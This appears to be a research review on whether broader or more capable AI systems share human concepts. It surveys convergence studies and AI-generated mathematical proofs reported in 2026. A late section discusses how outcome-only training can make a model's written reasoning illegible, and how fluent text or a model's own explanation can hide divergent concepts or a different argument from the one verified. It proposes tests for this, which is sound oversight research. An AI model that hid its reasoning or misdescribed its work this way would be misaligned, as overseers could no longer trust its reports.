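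Park also invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network a little further on examples that included them. When the examples were about angles, the network could then use the new cities in other tasks too. When they were about distances, it could use the new cities only for distances. When the extra training covered several tasks at once, some tasks interfered with placing the new cities on the shared map. A broad system may therefore have a human-like map but not use it for things it learns later.

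Park's experiment shows that training on a few related tasks can make networks' internal representations more alike. But all seven tasks are geometric, and Park used the same kind of network throughout, so the result may not hold for a system that learns tasks as different as surgery and tax law.

### Convergence that depends on conditions

Dolphins look like sharks because both need to move quickly through water, though their ancestors were very different. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that learners likewise come to share concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments. Similar conditions don't guarantee similar results, however. Squid hunt in the same water, but they have no backbone and a completely different shape.

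Some pressures affect every learner. Computation always uses resources, so a good concept has to reduce the amount needed. An apple has about 10²⁵ microscopic details, but for many purposes its position and momentum are enough. According to the essay, even aliens would likely have arithmetic and the idea of a solid object. They would probably have "apple" or "money" only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

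Its main example comes from image classifiers, which tiny changes to a photograph can fool. Other researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. These were harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change that got an elephant classified as a dinosaur made it green and added spikes. To form a human-like concept of an elephant, the network needed this consistency constraint as well as the photographs.

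The essay presents this as a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis, because convergence among similar learners doesn't show that a concept is part of the world's structure. A defender of natural abstractions replied that the relevant pressures, to predict well and save resources, are nearly universal. That would make the two hypotheses hard to tell apart for concepts such as "solid object". They could still differ over "good". The essay raises the concern that an AI's concept of "good" might match the human one in ordinary cases but diverge from it under strong optimisation. The same defender guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction either.

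Another commenter argued that AIs trained in a small world like chess will probably share many representations. In a game such as Age of Empires, where players can build up a world in many ways, the concepts a learner forms may depend more on what it happens to learn first. If this is right, the openness of a world makes learners' concepts diverge, which works against the convergence that breadth produces.

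Physics gives some reason to doubt that broader capability would bring concepts together. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and these don't always merge smoothly. When light shines into a cup, it forms bright curves on the bottom. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along these curves, and physicists need further concepts to describe how waves blur them into fringes. An AI that learned about the world at every scale might therefore end up with a patchwork instead of one shared ontology. Even a basic quantity like entropy can involve a choice, since the entropy of a gas in classical physics depends on how finely a physicist divides up its possible states.

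But two minds can share a patchwork of concepts. Physicists treat light as rays for some problems and as waves for others, and an AI could do the same. So the patchwork is a better reason to expect extra concepts at unfamiliar scales than to expect human concepts to disappear.

A stronger point in the same line of argument is that data other than text also reflects human concepts, because people choose what to photograph and build instruments to suit their own senses and theories. Adding more human datasets makes an AI broader without taking it outside the human point of view. A system that designed its own instruments and experiments might move beyond that point of view.

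### What the views predict

The views differ less about skill than about breadth:

| View | More skill at one task | More breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's curve | Extra concepts beyond human level | No separate prediction |
| Many-dimensional concepts | Useful concepts that need not be ours | Shared concepts mainly where tasks involve people |
| Yudkowsky's reply | Fairly good match for purely predictive concepts | Worse match for action, with missing reflective concepts |
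| Natural abstractions | More of the common pool for that task | Fewer missing concepts, perhaps more extra ones |
| Many tasks | Shortcuts can survive | Systems become more alike, and like us if our concepts are good enough |
| Convergent abstractions | Match depends on training and design | Match lasts while pressures and data stay similar |
| Argument from physics | Match at human scales | Extra concepts at scales where people have little experience |

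Most of these views allow for few missing human concepts in a system that becomes broader by learning from more human text and images, though Yudkowsky makes an exception, mainly for reflective concepts. The views differ more about a system that becomes broader by acting in the world, modelling itself or gathering its own data, and a narrow game player does almost none of this. To test the views, researchers would need to compare systems that are equally good at a shared task but differ in the range of tasks they can do, and look for concepts that humans lack as well as human concepts that the systems lack.

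## What do comparisons of larger and broader models show?

More capable models tend to treat the same things as similar, at least for broad categories, but they haven't become steadily more like people. Few studies deliberately vary how broad a model is, and the two clearest experiments use very small networks and have results that only partly agree.

### Do two systems pick the same neighbours?

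A probe can test for only one labelled concept at a time. To compare two whole systems, researchers usually check which items each one represents as similar. A system turns every photograph or caption into a list of activations, and two items count as similar if their lists are close together.

Suppose an image model receives photographs of a husky, a wolf and a poodle, and a language model receives their captions. The image model puts the husky closer to the wolf because they look alike, while the language model puts it closer to the poodle because both are pets.

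| Item | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | Poodle | No |
| Wolf | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Poodle | Husky | Husky | Yes |

The two systems agree on two items out of three, so their *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is 2/3. With larger collections, researchers compare the k nearest neighbours of each item:

score = average over all items of (neighbours that both systems pick / k)

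Two unrelated systems would score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. For three animals and one neighbour, that is 1/2, so a score of 2/3 isn't impressive. For 1,024 items and ten neighbours, it is about 1%.

This score doesn't measure how far apart items are. If the wolf were ten times further from both dogs in the language model, every nearest neighbour would stay the same. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure Park used for the map of cities, would change, because it compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

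A low score on either measure doesn't show what kind of divergence there is. The language model might lack a concept of looking like a wolf, or it might have the concept and give it little weight. A model can also score high despite having an extra concept that affects only a few items.

### Do better models agree more?

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on photographs of places. Models that did better on a benchmark of varied visual tasks agreed more with one another than weaker models did. The benchmark's average score reflects both skill and breadth, and the models also differed in design, training goal and training data.

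"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the image models represented as similar. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, matched the language models best, but they matched less well after further training to sort pictures into fixed categories. This is a rough test of what happens when a system becomes narrower, and the result fits the argument that training on many tasks makes systems alike. But the further training also replaced text with category labels, which could explain the drop by itself.

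Size can also create false agreement, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens. The first is through width. When a model has many activations and the test has few items, CKA scores show some similarity even between unrelated systems, roughly in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of items. In the comparison of image and language models, that ratio went as high as 8. The second is through depth, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while a 12-layer and a 48-layer model have 576, so the deeper model has more chances to match by luck.

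To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, and calculated

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below zero counted as zero. For example, an observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

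Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart items are. They describe the trend in CKA as largely gone, although a correlation of 0.45 means that some of it remains.

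The surviving agreement may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other car. In a collection of millions, an image model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million items. The overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew, so the fall isn't just a result of using more items. Agreement between image and language models also held steady when the nearest 1% of the collection, rather than the nearest ten items, counted as neighbours.

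Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues point out that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found may therefore be about categories such as cars and dogs. They also found that agreement rises as language models improve, but levels off for recent models.

Richer captions didn't close the gap either, which weakens the objection that the test is unfair because a caption that names a make of car contains nothing about the camera angle. The models seem to share the concept "car" but organise cars differently within it, and greater skill at predicting text doesn't remove the difference.

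### Science models on familiar and unfamiliar matter

Chess is a closed domain, so evidence from narrow systems that model nature is especially useful. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins. Some models receive a molecule as a string of text, and others receive the positions of its atoms in space.

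Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. But the models also differed in size and training data. UMA Medium and many of the others had trained on the database that supplied the test materials. Training on that database could make a model both more accurate on the test and more like UMA Medium, even if skill itself had no effect on similarity. Edamadaka and colleagues found that on materials like those they had trained on, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same design.

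The MACE-OFF family of models was an exception to the trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other strong models. It did worse than one of those models, Orb V3, on a more varied set of molecules. The researchers suggest that MACE-OFF learned a representation that works for a limited range of chemistry. The many-tasks argument predicts this for a skilled but narrow system.

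The comparison also included three general language models. Given molecules as text strings, they closely resembled the specialist models that use such strings, and they matched the atom-position models about as well as those specialists did. So their breadth hadn't led them to represent small molecules in a radically different way. However, the strings already specify which atoms are bonded to which, which may explain much of the similarity.

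Nearly all the models that had mostly trained on materials predicted energies badly for large, complex molecules of a kind they hadn't seen, yet they represented these molecules in almost the same way. By measures of overall structure, their representations agreed more than they had on familiar materials, although they agreed less on which examples were nearest neighbours. The shared representation lacked information that the models needed. On these molecules, models with the same design were more alike than models with the same training data.

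Agreement between models can come from a shared limitation, so it may be a poor sign that they have found the concepts that matter. Even where the models were accurate, Edamadaka and colleagues compared them only with one another, so the models' common representation of materials could consist of concepts that chemists already use, concepts that chemists lack, or a mixture.

### Does better vision become more human?

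Researchers have mapped which parts of a picture people find most useful for recognising the object in it. Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with the parts that image classifiers relied on. More accurate classifiers tended to match people less well. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents the same work, reports this trade-off in three separate datasets.

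Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, reported a similar decline in how well networks model the brain. Networks built for high performance were becoming worse at modelling the inferotemporal cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) takes up the same theme.

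These results concern greater skill at one task, sorting photographs into categories. They suggest the most accurate classifiers rely on features people don't use, which would count as extra concepts. But the networks also differed in design, so the studies can't show that skill alone caused the mismatch. Fel and colleagues trained "harmonized" networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people, and these matched people better than any other network they tested. The mismatch therefore depends at least partly on what developers train a network to do.

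*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) is a more controlled study with less gloomy results. Researchers trained over 600 models from scratch, varying model size and the amount of training data. As scale increased, the models' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, and the researchers predict a nearly perfect match for very large models. The match with activity in the visual cortex improved at first and then levelled off. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, larger models were becoming outwardly familiar faster than inwardly familiar.

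The kind of picture a model learns from also affects how closely it matches the brain. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied the model size, amount of training and type of training image for DINOv3, a family of models that learn from unlabelled pictures. Larger models predicted activity in the brain's higher visual regions more accurately. Models trained on photographs centred on people matched the brain better than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. The researchers suggest that this is because brains also learn from ordinary scenes, in which case some of the likeness between models and people comes from learning from similar scenes.

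These studies reach different conclusions about whether progress makes vision models more or less like brains, but they measure different things. A network can predict the average activity of a brain region quite well while relying on the wrong part of a picture. The decline in human likeness appeared among networks that developers optimised for accuracy, while the controlled studies varied size and data. None of these studies compared a model that does one visual task with an equally skilled model that does many.

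### Do language models group things as people do?

For words, researchers often show a person an anchor word and two others, and ask which of the two is closer in meaning to the anchor. The model's choice is the word whose activations are closer to the anchor's. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) uses 2,555 such triplets, each with at least 17 human judgements, and counts how often a model agrees with the majority. Random guessing would agree half the time.

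*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models' representations predict people's similarity judgements and align closely with patterns of brain activity. The models learned only by predicting text, so human-like concepts don't require a body or visual input, though people wrote the models' training text.

Models match people less well on concepts that depend on the senses. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with two earlier chatbots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on qualities such as emotion, but less close on sensory and motor ones, such as how something feels or how people handle it. GPT-4 was closer than GPT-3.5, and the researchers linked its gains to its additional training on images. The benefit seemed to extend to touch, which images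 don't record directly. This suggests that broader input may make concepts more human. But GPT-4 was also more capable in general, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of images from that of general capability.

Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied a different aspect of concepts, the balance between brevity and detail. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. The shorter version is easier to store and keeps what matters for safety, but it wouldn't help someone looking for a lost Labrador. Shani and colleagues found that language models tend to compress more than people do. They acknowledge that their measures are a proxy that doesn't capture everything about human abstraction.

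A difference in compression is subtler than a missing concept. A person and a model may both classify robins and penguins as birds, while only the person also tracks how much more typical a robin is. An overseer who tested only how the model classifies them would miss this difference.

A general system also may not have a single set of similarities to compare. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Suresh and colleagues, who found that the structure of people's concepts is consistent across cultures, while that of language models varies with the task. If a model groups animals by species in one task and by size in another, a high score on the first is weak evidence of a high score on the second. People can switch groupings too, but their underlying structure is apparently more stable.

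### Has anyone isolated breadth?

Several researchers have predicted that breadth brings models closer to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, argues that if brains and models are approaching the same representation of reality, models trained on a broader set of tasks should match brain activity better. To test this on existing models, researchers have to separate the effect of breadth from the effects of everything else developers changed at the same time. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares 35,000 three-item judgements from each of 77 open models with human data, then uses statistics to estimate the separate effects of size, design, amount of training text and other factors. This kind of analysis can identify factors that correlate with human likeness, but it is hard to assess a factor that rarely varies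 alone.

Park's experiment with the map of cities avoids most of these problems. Every network had the same design and saw 42 million training examples in total. The networks were also the same size, so the distortions that Gröger and colleagues describe shouldn't affect the comparison much. Representations became much more alike when networks learned two or three tasks instead of one.

However, Park generated a million distinct examples for each task, so a one-task network saw each example 42 times, while a three-task network saw each of three million examples 14 times. Some of the convergence could come from more varied data rather than more tasks. Training a one-task network on three million distinct examples would help separate these explanations.

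Park's results also show that networks can have the same concept but organise it differently. Linear probes recovered the cities' coordinates from every one-task network that had learned its task, even though the networks arranged the cities very differently. In this case, breadth changed how networks organised a human concept, not whether they had it. A probe for king safety might similarly succeed in both AlphaZero and a broad system even if the two organised chess very differently.

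Meng, Yang and colleagues varied breadth over a wider range in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026). They trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks. The tasks were about either whole numbers or permutations, which are orderings such as 3, 1, 4, 2. One permutation task was to count descents, the places where the next number is smaller. The ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents, from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 2.

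The researchers then used linear probes to look for mathematical properties that the networks had not been trained on. For transformers trained on whole numbers, the average probe score rose from 0.20 with one task to 0.37 with sixteen. For permutations, it rose from 0.21 with one task to 0.31 with eight and then fell slightly. An untrained network scored 0.215, so training on a single task added nothing on average. Training on more tasks made more of the human mathematical concepts readable, but the effect was modest, and a simpler kind of network showed no such trend.

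The evidence on similarity between networks was more mixed. Networks trained on one property each were more alike if their properties had a direct mathematical relation, with an average CKA of 0.14 compared with 0.09 for other pairs. For networks trained on four properties each, the average CKA was 0.29 with no related pairs of properties between the two networks, 0.28 with one, 0.27 with two and 0.36 with four. Individual results varied too much for these averages to be evidence of a trend.

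Even the four-property networks with no related pairs had an average CKA about three times that of unrelated one-property networks, though Meng and colleagues didn't design these two experiments to be compared. This fits Park's finding that networks trained on more tasks become more alike, whether or not the tasks match.

Their experiments also show why breadth is hard to isolate. Meng and colleagues kept total training fixed, so a network with more tasks had less practice at each. The transformer's accuracy at addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen. The broader network was therefore less skilled, and any difference in its concepts could come from its breadth or its lower skill. If the researchers had instead given every task the same amount of practice, the broader networks would have had more training overall.

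Which tasks a model is trained on can matter more than how many. After training on eight tasks, including adding 1 to a number, a transformer learned to subtract 1 with 72% accuracy from only twenty examples. When the original training did not include adding 1, its accuracy was 17%. Researchers who only count tasks could mistake the effect of one helpful task for an effect of breadth.

Neither experiment tests the kind of breadth that matters for general systems, because each experiment's tasks all involve one small world. A stronger design could train several copies of a network to play chess through self-play. One copy would learn only chess, and the others would also learn increasing numbers of very different tasks, such as predicting protein structures or controlling a robot. The added tasks should vary between copies so that no single task could explain the result. The researchers would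 compare the copies once after equal practice at chess and once at equal playing strength, since broader training might change how quickly a network learns the game.

Two more chess-only copies would serve as controls. One would receive as much total training as the broadest copy, and the other would play from more varied starting positions. At least some of the broad copies should learn without human text, because that text would supply human concepts directly.

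The researchers could then probe each copy for king safety, using both ordinary positions and positions unlike those in human games, and alter the activations to check whether the concept affects play. They would also need to search for extra concepts and try to teach them to people. If the broad copies matched human concepts better on the unusual positions, a general system would probably share more with us than AlphaZero does. If they also had more extra concepts, the results would support the weak reading of the argument from narrow to general AI and undermine the strong one.

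## Do general systems that outperform experts use concepts people cannot follow?

Since September 2026, general AI models have produced proofs for mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so we can examine general systems directly as well as by analogy with chess. Software has confirmed several of the proofs, but mathematicians mostly can't yet explain why they work. The proofs that people have begun to follow mostly extend known ideas, though at least one seems to contain a new concept. Nobody has shown that any of the proofs depends on a concept people can't learn.

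On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased general model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

Part of AlphaZero's strength comes from search, and some mathematical results may also come from trying more options than people can. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, copies of a model working in parallel, for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations. But according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every October result came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Trying more options is a less likely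 explanation for these results, though a model can still explore many dead ends with that much computing.

### What a computer check leaves open

Mathematicians can verify many of these proofs without understanding them by using Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes the statement and its proof as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel then checks every step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

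A proof can pass this check without giving a reader much insight. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n². One proof observes that this is true for n = 1 and that

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

so adding the next odd number always gives the next square. A reader can confirm the algebra and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Another proof arranges dots in a square and adds an L-shaped border, which always contains the next odd number of dots. Lean would accept the algebra, but most people learn more from the picture. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

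The code may also prove a slightly different statement from the one mathematicians care about. About 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the standard tests on many of them (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The results without Lean proofs are even less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and repaired 14 others.

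Even when the code proves the right statement, the paper published with it may contain a different argument. Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone who reads the paper to learn why the verified proof works may therefore be studying a different argument.

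### A code that looked alien

One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, a player colours many points using k colours. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the only colour allowed for the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because the player can guess the colour of one point and follow the rules from there. The conjecture says that the problem becomes hard if a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, no efficient method could reliably distinguish games in which a player can satisfy 99% of the rules from games in which no player can satisfy more than 1%. (This assumes, as most computer scientists do, that P and NP are different.)

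Proofs in this area often represent each colour as a long string of 0s and 1s, so that a few spot checks can expose a false answer. The usual choice is the *long code*. For three colours, it goes through the eight strings from 000 to 111 and records their first digit for colour 1, their second for colour 2 and their third for colour 3:

| Colour | Long code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 00001111 |
| 2 | 00110011 |
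| 3 | 01010101 |

Any two of these codes differ in four of their eight places, so a single error can't turn one into another. A *noise test* picks one of the strings from 000 to 111, occasionally changes a digit, and checks whether the code gives the same value for both versions, as a genuine code usually does.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's manuscript on the night of its release. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof introduces a new recursive code with a noise test, and described the code as "not the long code, not the short code – some alien craziness".

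This code is the clearest candidate for an extra concept in the October results. But bad writing can make a learnable concept look much stranger than it is, and much of Moshkovitz's frustration was with the writing. She complained of irrelevant citations and unclear passages, and found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. When she asked Astra, another OpenAI model, what the noise test guarantees, it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper.

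People invent new codes too. A few months before the release, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students used a new error-correcting code to prove a weaker, related result called the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, as 返朴's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof of the full conjecture that uses a more natural code. If so, mathematicians might not need the model's concept even if they could learn it. She also wrote that there is "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", so she doesn't seem to think the code is impossible to learn.

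The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, but experts had not fully confirmed the result when 返朴 reported on it in late October.

### How the Riemann proof works

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, Anthropic's general model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the library's statement of the hypothesis.

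The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a standard formula's error in estimating the number of primes up to X never grows much faster than √X. For X = 1,000,000, the formula gives 78,628 and the true number is 78,498, an error of 130.

Alpöge and Claude adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for a similar problem about equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution and counted how many times over it is zero there. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d can have at most d zeros, counted in this way. If it isn't zero everywhere, and it is zero at least m times over at each of N solutions, then

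N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d / m

With a degree of 1,000 and 20 zeros at each solution, there can be at most 50 solutions. The trick is to make m large without making d much larger.

The method doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, and nobody knows a fully satisfactory way to differentiate a number like 7. The new proof instead uses a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of a repeated zero. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude supplied key steps, including the chain's length, √X.

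Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of its central ideas is a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. This resembles Stepanov's argument, in which a polynomial with too many zeros for its degree must be zero everywhere.

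If Rubinstein's account is right, the proof combines ideas that a number theorist would recognise with a step nobody had thought of. Any extra concept Claude has here would then be a new way to connect familiar ideas, which is roughly what Schut and colleagues suspected of AlphaZero's extra concepts. But Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

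The proof seemed stranger than it was because it was so long. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only 6.6% of the original code belongs to the final argument. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, and much of it is established theory that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and a more readable one with about 300,000. The proof therefore differs from an endgame tablebase, which may have no shorter explanation.

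The 76,000 lines of code are not an explanation, however. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof. Rubinstein's written account had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Others have produced versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with extensive help from AI. Root.cz reported that by the beginning of December, nobody had completed a full independent human review of these accounts.

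Schut and colleagues tested whether someone had learned a concept by checking whether they could use it successfully on new cases, and the same test could be applied here. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. The extension relies on three outside assumptions, and experts still have to check that these match the published theorems. If the extension holds up, the method is useful beyond the original proof. But if an AI did most of the work on the extension, this is more like a student network learning from AlphaZero than a grandmaster learning from it.

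### Stamina or new ideas?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI produced a dense, 166-page proof that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

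People nevertheless devised the broad strategy. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, OpenAI used the same general approach as Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced related results the night before. That approach came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Tao (2026) describes it in ordinary language. The approach starts with a flow and adds a small ripple that varies over much shorter distances. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, while the ripple barely affects the flow. The process then repeats with a finer ripple. If each stage took half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages would fit into a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

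A person can therefore understand the plan even if they can't follow the 166 pages. This is weaker evidence about the verified proof, because Hansen and colleagues showed that the Lean code doesn't match the paper.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Following one of the routes that experts had expected, they used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then argued that an exact solution lies nearby. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls this strategy broadly clear but says the paper needs more work. Hindustan Times reported in late November that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and that no outsider had confirmed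 that the formal statement matched the real problem.

OpenAI's model also produced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. OpenAI had not released the written proof when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported their verdict. The proof does not resolve the other half of the prize problem, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts.

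The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. The AI may therefore have outperformed people mainly through stamina. No human has followed every step of its proof, but that could be because there are so many steps, not because any of them is beyond human understanding.

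### Concepts that a model can't put into words

A finished proof shows only some of the concepts that helped a model find it. Mathematicians often leave out the intuitions that led them to an idea, and a model might likewise have useful internal quantities that never appear in its papers. Researchers have to study the model's activations to look for these quantities.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied verbalizable representations in language models, which are those that can be put into words. Knowing which representations are verbalizable can help an overseer decide when to trust what a model says about itself. But the worry about alien concepts mainly concerns representations that can't be put into words, and a catalogue of the verbalizable ones can't show how many of these there are or how much the model relies on them.

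A concept that a model can't put into words may still be easy for people to understand. Othello-GPT could output only moves, but researchers could recognise the board inside it. Conversely, the Unique Games manuscript describes its new code in words, but an expert still found it baffling. An internal quantity is a strong candidate for an unteachable concept only if it affects the model's answers, the model can't explain it, researchers can't interpret it by other means, and people fail to learn it from good examples.

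General models have an advantage over AlphaZero here because people can ask them questions. The grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from. Moshkovitz, in contrast, could ask Astra about the noise test, and Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write his account. A model's explanation still needs checking, because it could be clear and persuasive but describe a different argument from the one Lean verified.

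### Does strange writing mean strange thinking?

Many general models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer something to read. But training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't favour readable reasoning, and it can make the text harder to follow. A model may drop grammar, mix languages or use ordinary words in unusual ways.

Such text can still express familiar concepts. A doctor who writes "pt c/o SOB" means that a patient complains of shortness of breath, which anyone can understand once they know the abbreviations. Fluent text can also hide a concept that differs from ours. A model might write "safe" in clear sentences while using a concept of safety that matches ours only in ordinary situations. An overseer who judged only the style would miss this off-distribution mismatch.

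Researchers could test whether a model's strange wording reflects strange concepts by translating the odd passages into plain language, giving the model the translation in place of its own text, and checking whether it still solves the problem. If it reliably does, the odd wording probably didn't express anything that ordinary language can't. If it fails, the translation may have lost an important concept, or the model may work badly with an unfamiliar style. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the model translations of reasoning they already understand.

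Outsiders can't do this for most of the October proofs. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, and for those ten it released compressed summaries of the model's attempts instead of the full reasoning. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

### How much still comes from people?

These models learned from human text, which supplies human concepts directly, and they worked on problems people had chosen. Alpöge also steered Claude towards a promising approach. Metz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents during the Navier–Stokes effort. The October results involved less guidance, but the model could still draw on everything mathematicians had written about a problem.

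Proofs in Lean are also connected to human concepts because they can introduce a new object only by defining it in terms of existing ones, and for these problems the definitions lead back to a library that people built. A patient reader can therefore trace the definition of even a strange object step by step, but may still not see why the object is useful. Seeing that is usually the harder part of learning a concept.

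A formally stated problem is also nearly a closed domain, because the rules determine which steps are valid and the statement to be proved fixes the goal. But mathematics leaves much more room for extra concepts than chess does, since a proof can introduce new definitions whenever they help.

The familiar ideas in these proofs are therefore weak evidence about future systems. A model that has learned from human mathematics would probably use methods like Stepanov's or Balaban's whether or not later systems move away from human concepts. An unfamiliar idea such as the Unique Games code is more informative, because the model produced it despite learning from human mathematics. But we can't tell from one example how common such ideas are. Nobody has sorted the 372 sets of results by how unfamiliar their concepts are, and mathematicians have paid most attention to the famous problems.

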